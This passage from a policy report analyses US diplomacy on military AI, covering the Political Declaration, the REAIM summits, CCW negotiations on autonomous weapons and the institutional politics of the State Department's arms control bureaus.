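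It is unclear whether ACN, which Assistant Secretary Yeaw runs, or ET is now responsible for the Declaration. DiNanno did not mention it when describing the work of either bureau to the Senate in March 2026. An endorser that wanted to revive the working groups would first have to find out which bureau to contact.

### The REAIM summits

A parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has continued without much American help. The Netherlands started the series in The Hague in 2023 and has organized it with South Korea and other medium-sized powers. Companies, academics and campaigners attend as well as governments. At each summit, the states present could endorse a non-binding document.

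| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Between 50 and a little over 60, depending on the source | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 on a later list | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse |

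The Hague document was a short appeal to develop and use military AI responsibly. Human rights experts said it failed to deal with AI-guided drones, among other things, Reuters reported. The Seoul document was more specific, with 20 actions. It called on governments to look beyond weapons to software that supports combat decisions, cyber operations and electronic warfare, and to keep AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. It also called for appropriate human involvement and for systems whose output people can understand and trace.

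China, India and Israel attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse its outcome. The organizers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Israel endorsed the American Declaration at around the same time, so it may have preferred the American wording or wanted to align itself with the United States.

Spain's summit moved from September 2025 to February 2026. The Pathways document covers much of the same ground as the Declaration, including legal reviews, testing and training, but goes further in places. One paragraph in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's copy calls on states to keep audit trails throughout a system's life and to have mechanisms for reporting incidents and learning from them. The document also encourages governments to share information about their national oversight, where national security allows.

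Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the joint declaration. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported two explanations. Several delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of joint statements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defense minister compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments see the case for restrictions but fear limiting themselves while adversaries do not.

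The list of states on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page partly supports the first explanation. At least 36 of the 45 had also endorsed the American Declaration, so most of the American Declaration's endorsers will still sign this kind of text without the United States. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which endorsed the American Declaration in 2023, are missing. All three border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, and they may not have wanted to join a statement that the United States had declined. Other absentees, such as Malawi and San Marino, probably had more ordinary reasons.

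Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have officially explained its decision. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegate at the summit promised continued exchanges and practical cooperation on military AI. Both countries sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

Analysts disagree about how much this matters. Horowitz and Kahn think that medium-sized powers should carry on whether or not the United States and China take part, and that REAIM could take over the training and advice once provided under the Declaration. In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, Harjani and Liu agree that the series can survive but are concerned about the drop in endorsements. They also note that the Pathways document left out three recommendations from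 REAIM's own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear launch decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. By late February 2026, no country had offered to host a fourth summit.

Horowitz and Kahn are probably right about small militaries that need help writing their first AI policy, because Dutch or South Korean advice may be as useful to them as American advice. But REAIM can do much less about an AI arms race between the United States and China if neither country takes part.

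### Has any endorser changed what it does?

No state seems to have publicly cited the Declaration as its reason for changing a policy, publishing a weapons review or altering a weapons program. The following evidence comes closest to showing implementation.

South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands told the first plenary about policies they were developing to implement the principles. These policies are the most promising lead on the Declaration's influence, because they were apparently meant for that purpose. But the meeting summaries do not describe the policies or record whether any had taken effect. South Korea and the Netherlands were also running REAIM, and might have written similar policies without the Declaration.

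Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, said that allies were using the Pentagon's resources, and the main designer of its toolkit reported "incredibly positive feedback" from the plenary. But the toolkit applies the Pentagon's own principles, which are older than the Declaration. The meetings gave the toolkit a larger audience. It would be an achievement if an allied test office adopted some of its methods, but none seems to have said publicly that it has.

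Paul Robards, Australia's chief defense data integration officer, described signing up to the international blueprint for responsible military AI as part of a commitment to "building trust with our partners and allies". Building trust is a diplomatic benefit, and perhaps a common motive for endorsing, but it does not require Australia to change how it tests or uses military AI.

Israel, which endorsed the Declaration, drew on it selectively in its submission to the UN. Its list of practical measures repeats, often word for word, the Declaration's language on legal reviews, appropriate care and oversight by senior officials. It omits the measures on training, testing, auditing, bias, well-defined uses and safeguards such as switching a system off. Israel was offering a few basic, widely shared ideas rather than reporting on its compliance, so the omissions do not prove that it ignores those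 measures. But the omitted measures are the ones that would affect targeting software most directly.

Endorsers may have made changes despite the lack of public cases, because militaries keep much of this work secret. A staff officer could have come home from Maryland with a better testing checklist, for example, without any public record of it. Most of the early endorsers also belonged to NATO, which had already adopted similar principles, so even a visible improvement would be hard to attribute to the Declaration. But the endorsers had promised to release appropriate information about how they were carrying it out. If several of them had made significant changes, at least one would probably have wanted to publicize them, especially while the United States was still organizing events to celebrate progress.

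## Was the Declaration a limit on military AI or an alternative to a treaty?

The Declaration may have been a first step toward firmer rules. On that view, it got dozens of governments to accept as much as their armed forces then would, and gave them something to build on. Steene and Jenks call it "an important first step, but still only a first step". A more suspicious view is that it was a substitute, which let the United States appear to lead on military AI while it resisted a treaty that would have restricted its weapons. Both views could be partly right, since the officials who worked on the text may have wanted different things from it. The best evidence is what American diplomats did in Geneva, where a treaty on autonomous weapons was under discussion.

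### What the treaty campaign wants

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with protocols that restrict particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind people. Its parties, now 128, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group was to write the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be legally binding.

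Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, wants a binding treaty and counts 130 countries in favor of one. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for rules that keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch made similar demands in a 2025 report, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026).

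"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Its supporters generally mean that a person must understand how the weapon will behave, must limit what it can attack, where and for how long, and must be able to intervene. Suppose an army sends out a drone to patrol for six hours and attack any armored vehicle it recognizes. A treaty based on meaningful human control might make the commander shorten the patrol, confine it to an area without civilians and keep a radio link to call the drone off. Under the Declaration, the army would have to define the drone's purpose, test it, train the commander and add an appropriate safeguard. It could still let the drone attack vehicles across a whole province all day if it judged that appropriate. If the drone were designed to recognize and attack soldiers instead of vehicles, the campaign would want it banned, but the Declaration would treat it like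 any other system.

The Declaration covers software that only recommends targets, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might not. A government could therefore sensibly support both. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States called the Declaration "complementary to but independent from" the Geneva talks.

### The American position in Geneva

The United States opposed a treaty before it issued the Declaration. In December 2021, a US official in Geneva rejected a legally binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). The Declaration, which came out fourteen months later, covers far more than weapons and belongs to a separate process. But it is also a non-binding code of conduct, which makes it more plausible that it was an alternative to a treaty.

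A month after the launch, though, the State Department described a treaty as premature rather than wrong in principle. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiations were "likely to fail" while states disagreed so fundamentally about what they were regulating. The spokesperson argued that the experts should first clarify how existing law restricts autonomous weapons and could then "responsibly develop" a treaty.

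By 2024 the United States and nine co-sponsors, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, had proposed a set of Draft Articles, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The articles would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target civilians, to cause civilian harm that would always be excessive or to carry out attacks for which no commander would be responsible. Soldiers who relied on a weapon's autonomous functions would have to do so in good faith and with due diligence, taking into account the functions' expected performance and the alternatives. The articles are more specific than the Declaration. But they would probably have placed few new limits on the United States, because the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and the United States presented the articles as a way of applying that law.

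It would not accept "meaningful human control". The 2024 submission argues that control is different from judgment. An operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively approving whatever strikes the machine recommends. Conversely, the Air Force has a system that takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground and returns it once the danger has passed. This is a good argument that control is not enough, but a weaker one against requiring it, since a treaty could require judgment as well. The Declaration doesn't ensure judgment either, since its final text mentions it only as something that training should make possible.

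*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the American delegation again refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected. Varella, who works for a peace organization that supports a treaty, connects the refusal to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic a few weeks earlier. The dispute may have hardened the American position, but US officials had been arguing against a focus on control since at least 2018.

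By September the experts were close to agreeing on a draft. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records first reactions to the chair's latest version. Canada and South Korea were ready to accept it unchanged, and Australia and Japan broadly supported it. The American delegate also praised the draft, saying it handled prohibitions and regulations well and gave the talks a robust basis for moving forward. The delegate described the remaining work as "really a technical exercise" of stating the law accurately.

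Diplomats gave a less friendly account outside the room. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, quoted a senior diplomat who said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Others said the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, and that Washington had formally asked at least six countries to back its position. One diplomat took the requests as a sign that the Americans wanted a consensus. Both accounts could be accurate, because technical changes can matter a great deal. The chair had just deleted a paragraph, partly because some delegations thought the word "shall" sounded like treaty language. According to a second United Nations transcript, Chile's delegate regretted the deletion because the paragraph had prohibited manufacturing autonomous weapons that could not be used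 lawfully.

It is hard to tell whether State and the Pentagon disagreed about any of this. Neither seems to have publicly dissented from the American position. The 2024 submission takes its definition of an autonomous weapon and its standard of human judgment from Directive 3000.09, and quotes the Pentagon's manual on the law of war. State's diplomats most likely defended a position that came largely from the Pentagon. That would fit how the interagency process normally works, but it is an inference, and the arms control bureau may have argued for more in private.

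### Votes in the General Assembly

The United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023. In December 2024 it voted for a second, which passed by 166 to 3 and arranged consultations in New York. That month it also supported the Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain, which Russia and North Korea opposed. But in December 2025 it was one of six countries, including Russia and Israel, that voted against the next resolution on autonomous weapons, which 164 countries supported.

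American diplomats had a veto in Geneva but not in New York, and had always preferred Geneva. In the 2024 submission, the United States welcomed the first resolution's recognition of the expert group but warned that work elsewhere could lead to "fragmentation and divergent approaches". In 2025 it still called the group "the best forum" for the subject in a statement to the Assembly's disarmament committee. This preference can't explain the change of vote by itself, because it was just as strong in 2023 and 2024. Two likely reasons are the new administration and the 2025 resolution's language about future negotiations.

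### What the review conference decided

The CCW's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The United States had asked, in a paper submitted on November 4, for five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument.

According to Edwards, the paper argued that states could adopt non-binding rules sooner and update them more easily as technology changed. It said such rules would also avoid leaving countries that ratified a treaty under different law from those that did not. The paper disputed the need for new prohibitions, arguing that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate and that careful use of autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians.

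The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and the parties will decide afterward whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had wanted five years and a promise that the result would be non-binding, but got neither. The campaign also failed to get the negotiations it wanted, which it had argued could be finished in one year.

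The Swiss ambassador who presided defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complaining that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". On autonomous weapons, at least, the institute publicly opposed the position American diplomats had to defend.

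ABC News reported that advocacy groups blamed Russia most, so the United States may not have been the decisive obstacle. But in its paper, the United States had asked the conference not to start treaty negotiations.

States that want a treaty can get around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state or group of states can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority (at least 65) agrees, a negotiating conference must follow. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. That would be just enough, although some might not want a conference that the United States and Russia refused to attend. The United States could not veto a treaty made this way but would not have to join it.

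### Criticisms of the Declaration and the replies

The Declaration is vague because most of its measures depend on what is "appropriate". The United States replies that no single standard suits every weapon. The Phalanx gun, which protects ships from incoming missiles, works better with very little human involvement because a human gunner would be too slow. That is true, and "meaningful" is not precise either. But the Draft Articles show that American lawyers could be more specific about weapons when they wanted to.

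The Declaration's lack of verification is also a fair criticism, but a treaty might not be much easier to verify. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't could be the same machine running different software, and few armies would show their code to inspectors. In September, Türkiye said it understood that the experts' text did not require anyone to share source code or training data, according to another United Nations transcript. A treaty's advantage would be mainly legal. Military lawyers would have to apply it, and other governments could accuse a state that ignored it of breaking the law, not just a promise.

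The Declaration forbids no use of AI, which is perhaps its most serious problem. Its defenders can answer that a document covering everything from missiles to payroll is the wrong place for prohibitions, and that the United States proposed some separately in Geneva. But those proposals mostly prohibited what was already illegal. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be different, since an army might well want such weapons to guard a border or clear a trench, but the Draft Articles would allow them.

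China and Russia stayed out of the Declaration and might stay out of a treaty too. Russia opposed one in Geneva, and China told the experts in September that it had made concessions but still had concerns. Stop Killer Robots argues that willing states should go ahead regardless. A treaty can influence countries that never join it, as the landmine ban has to some extent. The United States is also in a weak position to object that a treaty would bind only some countries, because it launched the Declaration without its main rivals.

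### A first step or a substitute?

The US military would probably have accepted a more demanding Declaration. The drafters removed the sentence on nuclear weapons, for example, although it repeated an existing American promise. In 2024 the United States also endorsed the more detailed document from the Seoul REAIM summit. The drafters may have had to ask for less than the Pentagon would tolerate so that dozens of governments would endorse the text, but that limit would not have come from the US military.

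The Declaration commits endorsers to refine its measures or add new ones as they see fit, but there is no public sign that they ever did.

In March 2023 the State Department argued that a treaty could come later, once states had clarified how the law applied. By September 2026 the experts had done much of that work, and the American delegate called their draft a good basis for moving forward. Two months later the United States asked for five more years and a non-binding result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a first step toward a treaty. This doesn't prove that the 2023 argument was insincere, because a different administration was in charge by 2026. But the Biden administration had also rejected a binding instrument in 2021, before it had a Declaration to offer instead.

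The Declaration probably did not stop a treaty, because the consensus rule let the United States block negotiations with or without an alternative. If Washington had needed the Declaration to fend off a treaty, it would probably have promoted it hardest in 2025 and 2026, when a treaty seemed closest, but it let the meetings lapse. The arguments that Edwards quotes from the November paper are about existing law and the benefits of flexible rules, and neither they nor the campaign's August briefing mentions the Declaration. The Declaration reflected a long-standing American preference for non-binding rules, and may have made that preference look better in 2023 and 2024.

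### Rules in American law

Some members of Congress have sought binding domestic rules. In June 2026 several Democrats introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI, including one from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Senate Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted most of the Coons-Reed text into its annual defense bill, which the committee finished on June 10, according to the Arms Control Association. It also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The bill's ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon goes back to a bipartisan 2023 proposal, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had wanted to extend it to nuclear targeting.

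Parts of the bill would restrict the military little, since American policy already keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches. The requirement that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, with enough data to monitor what it is doing, could restrict the military more. One of the main military reasons for autonomy is that an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. If the Pentagon had to read the requirement strictly, it might have to give up weapons that keep attacking after the link is lost, a restraint that nothing in the Declaration imposes. But the same bill would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, so the requirement may not have been meant that strictly.

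## What would make an arms control office favour restraint or advantage?

The State Department launched a declaration that placed few demands on the American military, and its diplomats later opposed negotiating a treaty that might have placed more. That record could have come from an office that never wanted restraint or from one that wanted it and lost the argument. Five things might explain how such an office behaves: its mission and the people it attracts, its need to produce agreements, orders from the president, service to allies, and dependence on the Pentagon's consent. All five may be partly true, but they predict different behaviour, and each could be contradicted by evidence.

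### Mission and staff

The State Department's arms control work is based on the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The act describes its purpose as reducing and controlling armaments "looking toward ultimate world disarmament". An office with such an idealistic charter should attract people who believe in limits on arms and who will argue for them once inside.

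Until 1999, arms control officials had their own agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). When Congress abolished it, it cut the phrase "a new agency of peace" from the law. It also cut a paragraph saying that arms control had to be consistent with national security policy as a whole. The same paragraph had called for a central organization that could give its recommendations to the president and Congress, so cutting it was not clearly a gain for arms controllers. The Secretary of State, who has many other responsibilities, took over the work.

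The most useful evidence about the staff comes from Poblete, a critic of theirs, who told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that some officials were still "pining" for ACDA decades later, that others promoted the views of foreign governments, and that people moved back and forth between the bureaus and advocacy groups. Poblete had quarreled with some of these colleagues and may have exaggerated, but the complaint that officials care too much about arms control is still decent evidence that some of them do care about it.

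Some staff in the bureaus have more reason than others to fight for a limit. Career diplomats usually change posts every few years, so they have less at stake than a civil servant who spends decades on one subject. Poblete also mentioned military personnel, who bring expertise but will return to a service that may dislike the limit under discussion. Poblete wanted to remove career diplomats from the T family and give technical experts better chances of promotion. That would probably make the staff more attached to the subject, but not necessarily to restraint, since someone who spends a career detecting cheating may come to distrust agreements.

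If mission and staff matter most, internal records should show career officials arguing for limits under presidents of both parties, even when they expected to lose. The explanation fails if those officials asked for weaker limits than the Pentagon would have accepted, or changed their advice whenever new appointees arrived.

### The duty to judge other countries

The U.S. Code also gives the department a job that has little to do with limiting the United States. The department writes a report on which countries are keeping their arms control agreements, and the president must send it to Congress by April 15 each year. The report must cover American conduct, but it must also assess any damage that other countries' violations have done to American security and recommend a response. If the president misses the deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send a substitute that covers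 only other countries.

The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) devotes about four of its 51 pages to the United States and most of the rest to other countries, above all North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. The department found that the United States had complied with all its obligations. It relies on review groups inside the Pentagon for the military's compliance.

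The United States may well have complied, and several of the others clearly had not, so this imbalance doesn't prove bias. But officials who build cases against rivals every year may come to see arms control mainly as a way of catching them in violations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized an edition from Trump's first term for accusing other countries on little evidence.

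The public 2025 edition of the yearly report also had no chapter on the Declaration, so Congress did not learn from it whether the United States, or anyone else, was following the Declaration's principles. The department did assess in that edition how other states had followed the Vienna Document, a non-binding arrangement for military transparency in Europe. The department uses "compliance" for legally binding agreements and "adherence" for political promises. The law requires it to judge other countries on both, but the United States only on obligations it has taken on in agreements.

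### Agreements to show

The success of a weapons limit is hard to observe, since its main result may be that a war doesn't happen, while signatures are easy to count. An office that has to show results therefore has a reason to prefer a text that many governments will sign soon, which is usually a weak one. A non-binding text is also easier for the US to adopt, because a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, while a political commitment may need no Senate vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*.

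Arms control negotiators can point to little in the budget as a result of their work. DiNanno put the T family's combined budget at $9.1 billion a year, of which almost $9 billion was foreign assistance. Most of that money has nothing to do with limiting weapons, and an office does not get more of it by negotiating a limit.

If an office wants only signatures, its effort should peak when governments sign, and its texts should get softer as more governments join. The Declaration fits this explanation fairly well, given its softened wording and the lack of visible results after governments signed. But such an office would have had little reason to set up working groups, and the change of administration explains the lack of visible results at least as well. A case in which the office turned away willing signatories to keep a demanding clause would refute the explanation more clearly.

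### The president and the appointees

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act puts the Secretary's work "under the direction of the President". The president also nominates the under secretary and the assistant secretaries, who decide which papers reach the Secretary and what instructions delegations receive. Career officials can argue or delay, but a diplomat in Geneva has to follow the instructions.

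If the president and political appointees matter most, positions should change within months of a new one taking office, even though the staff and the weapons are much the same. Positions that survive a change of president are evidence against this explanation. The record on autonomous weapons is mixed. The United States changed its vote in the General Assembly after Trump returned to office, but it continued to oppose a binding treaty.

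Appointees may also shape the yearly compliance report. The chapter on biological weapons covered only Russia in the 2018 edition. The 2019 edition added profiles of other countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington. New intelligence may explain some of the change. But Poblete, who ran the bureau for part of that period, later urged Congress to expand the report "dramatically", so her preferences probably mattered too.

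In a small case of political direction, Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, that the US government would rename AI "super intelligence". *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (Lee, 2026) reported that, on the same day, a deputy assistant secretary of state told the bureau that deals with the UN to change the term "in our documents and positions". An executive order soon extended the change to the whole executive branch. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that a cable in October applied it to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but left legal language and historical records alone.

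The cable shows that the president can change how a whole department writes in about a month, without any change in the technology or the law. But the change was incomplete. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that called a program its main effort on "Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down.

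The change of term proves very little about policy. It took no weapons or funding from any department, so none had much reason to resist it. The executive order also defines "super intelligence" by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI, so the same rules cover the same machines. The American position in Geneva had reportedly hardened in the months before September, while diplomats still wrote "AI". The main practical effect may be confusion. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human abilities, and a foreign diplomat could easily think that an American proposal on "super intelligence" was only about those, even though the order's definition would also cover payroll software.

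### Allies

Arms control diplomats spend much of their time on countries that depend on American protection. DiNanno's list of the arms control bureau's duties included extended deterrence, the promise to defend allies with American forces and, if necessary, nuclear weapons. Those allies may welcome a treaty that removes missiles aimed at them and oppose one that removes the forces defending them. An office that serves them would favor restraint in the first case and resist it in the second, whatever its staff believed.

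An arms control office can also serve an alliance by persuading its members to accept the end of a treaty. Poblete told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the bureau's legal mandate was "indispensable" in winning allied support over Russia's violations of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States then left the treaty.

American positions should therefore follow the wishes of the allies most exposed to attack. The Declaration fits that prediction, since allies made up most of its early endorsers and probably influenced its wording. The Geneva talks fit less well, since the United States reportedly asked for late changes to a draft that several close allies already supported.

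### The Pentagon's consent

The Pentagon can hold up a proposal during clearance, and the law also gives it some other powers. The U.S. Code entitles an Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance to take part in almost every interagency group that deals with those subjects. But the Secretary of Defense can exclude that official from meetings on some of the most secret programs, as long as Congress receives written notice. Under another section of the Code, if the Secretary of Defense thinks the yearly compliance report has missed a significant violation, the president must refer the matter to State for an interagency review.

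State's power to question American weapons has shrunk. In 1994, Congress repealed a requirement for ACDA's director to analyze how certain military proposals would affect arms control, an assessment that might embarrass the Pentagon. The U.S. Code still requires other agencies to give State detailed information about such proposals, including those involving "technology with potential military application", which presumably covers a good deal of military AI.

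If military consent is decisive, American proposals should never go further than what the armed forces already do or have decided to give up. Most of the Declaration came from the Pentagon's own rules, which fits this explanation. A limit that a president accepted over the recorded objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would refute at least the strong form of it.

A lack of recorded objections is harder to interpret, because officials who expect the Pentagon to refuse a proposal may never write it down. The best evidence would be drafts from before clearance. Historians may eventually find some, because the law requires the State Department to keep instructions, position papers and draft texts for arms control agreements that the United States has joined. However, a non-binding declaration may not count as such an agreement.

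### When is a demand for verification sincere?

Verification can make a limit last. If two rivals agree to keep no more than 1,000 missiles each but can't count each other's, both have a reason to hide a few extra, and suspicion alone may destroy the agreement. Inspections reduce the suspicion, and with it the reason to cheat. Paul Nitze, who advised Ronald Reagan on arms control, thought verification was good enough if it would reveal militarily significant cheating in time to respond. By that standard, verification could still be good enough if inspectors missed ten hidden missiles, but not if they missed 500.

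Anyone who wants to block an arms control agreement can demand certainty about compliance, which no inspection can provide. American law leans slightly in this direction. When the Secretary of State reports to Congress on how far an agreement can be verified, the Secretary must assume that the other side could use any form of concealment that the text does not expressly prohibit. The same section of the U.S. Code also used to say that agreements should be "adequately verified", until Congress removed "adequately" in 1999. The assumption is prudent and encourages negotiators to prohibit concealment, and the section does not rule out agreements that are hard to verify. But opponents of such agreements can cite the official worst-case assessment that it requires.

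AI makes it harder to tell whether an official's objection to an arms control limit is sincere or an excuse. An army could remove the human approval step from thousands of drones in one software update, turning a trivial violation into a decisive one overnight. An official who doubts that anyone could verify a requirement for human approval may be right.

One way to tell whether an office favours restraint or advantage is to ask what evidence would be enough for it to accept a limit. A sincere negotiator should be able to answer, and should be willing to fund the necessary research and accept the same inspections at home. Congress can check part of this, because State must report how much of its research money goes to verification and how many full-time specialists each agency assigns to it. Someone who wants to block a limit is more likely to add a new condition whenever the other side meets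 the last one.

Another warning sign is an office applying its standards inconsistently. DiNanno insists on agreements that are "verifiable and enforceable", but in November 2026 the United States asked for non-binding rules on autonomous weapons, which nobody could have enforced. In practice, this applies the strictest standard to the agreements that would restrain the United States. The best defense is that a country gives up less under a non-binding rule, so the rule needs less checking.

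How officials respond when they think another country has cheated also matters. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 DiNanno cited alleged Russian and Chinese nuclear tests when he said Trump was prepared to resume American testing. Officials who wanted to preserve the limit on testing would probably have used the same evidence to ask for better monitoring.

### Can restraint serve the national interest?

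In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, intended to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for.

An arms control agreement can restrain the United States and still strengthen its position. If the United States and a rival each have missiles that a surprise attack could destroy, each knows in a crisis that it may lose them by waiting, and that the other has the same fear. Either might therefore fire first. If both give up their most vulnerable missiles and keep ones that would survive an attack, both can safely wait. The United States would be safer, even though it had given up weapons it might have wanted.

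This view is now common in Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) describes agreements with adversaries as a way the United States has tried to advance its security interests. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), some people think such agreements restrain American forces too much while doing little to restrain adversaries.

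The main objection to Schelling and Halperin is that two sides can share an interest in having some limit and still disagree about which one. Each side will prefer a limit that hurts the other more, and a side that expects to win an arms race may prefer none. American officials who are confident of their lead in AI could easily reason this way. A lead does not protect a country from accidents or from a rival's panic, but that argument will persuade only officials who take those dangers seriously.

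Realists, who think that states mainly pursue power and security, doubt that agreements change much. Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states may keep most of their agreements only because those agreements require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. The destruction of the American chemical arsenal partly supports this view. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, as a treaty required, but in 1985, years before that treaty existed, Congress had already ordered most of it destroyed.

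The best answer to the realists is that how much a state loses by accepting a limit depends on what the other side gives up. A military may refuse to scrap a missile for nothing but agree readily if its rival scraps two. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States destroyed 846 of its own and the Soviet Union more than twice as many. Both states were pursuing their own interests when they gave up these recently built weapons. The realist objection is much stronger against a text like the Declaration. China and Russia did not join it and offered nothing in return, so the Pentagon had little reason to give anything up.

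## Which side did the arms controllers take in disputes with the Pentagon?

Past disputes over missiles, nuclear tests, mines and chemical weapons are the best evidence of what arms control officials want when a limit would require the American military to give something up. Until 1999, the State Department had its own arms control staff, separate from ACDA, and the two often disagreed. The Pentagon was also divided, between the Secretary of Defense's civilian staff and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, who advise the president directly.

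Much of the insider account of these disputes up to the mid-1990s comes from Thomas Graham, a lawyer who worked at ACDA from 1970 to 1997, in an oral history and in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* (Graham, 2021). Graham is well informed and often generous to opponents, but he believed in arms control and tends to portray himself as having been right. Declassified papers confirm some of his account. Most of the internal papers from the disputes since 2001 are still secret, so accounts of those rely on public statements and press reports.

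### ACDA as an independent agency

ACDA had about 250 employees in 1993 and worked inside the State Department's building. Its main advantage was its director's legal right to a seat at NSC meetings on arms control, where the director could disagree with the Secretary of State in front of the president. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) argues that without ACDA the United States would not have achieved the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 or the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. The association advocates for arms control, and President Kennedy's own interest in a test ban probably mattered at least as much as ACDA.

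ACDA's independence did not protect it from its opponents. After the first US-Soviet agreements on long-range missiles in 1972, Senator Henry Jackson accused the negotiators of leaving American missiles open to a surprise attack. General Royal Allison, who represented the Joint Chiefs in the talks, said this was wrong and lost his post, according to Graham. Jackson then got General Edward Rowny appointed in Allison's place, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs wanted someone else. The Nixon White House announced a 30 percent cut in ACDA's budget and put State in charge of the negotiations.

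The agency recovered within a few years. But in 1983 Rowny, by then Ronald Reagan's negotiator on long-range weapons, sent ACDA's incoming director a memo criticizing about 20 arms control officials. It described one of them as wanting "agreement at any price". When senators demanded an explanation, Rowny blamed an aide. ACDA staff knew that arguing for a limit could damage their careers, and Allison's case showed that it could damage officers' careers too.

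### Missiles in Europe, 1982

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of SS-20s, mobile nuclear missiles that could hit almost any target in Western Europe. NATO planned to respond by deploying two kinds of American missile from 1983, the fast, accurate Pershing II ballistic missile and a slower cruise missile. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Assistant Secretary Richard Perle persuaded Reagan to first propose a "zero option", under which the United States would cancel both weapons if the Soviets scrapped all their intermediate-range missiles.

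*A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, quotes Weinberger telling the NSC that the Soviets would "certainly reject" the idea and that the United States would look good either way. ACDA's acting director asked only for further study.

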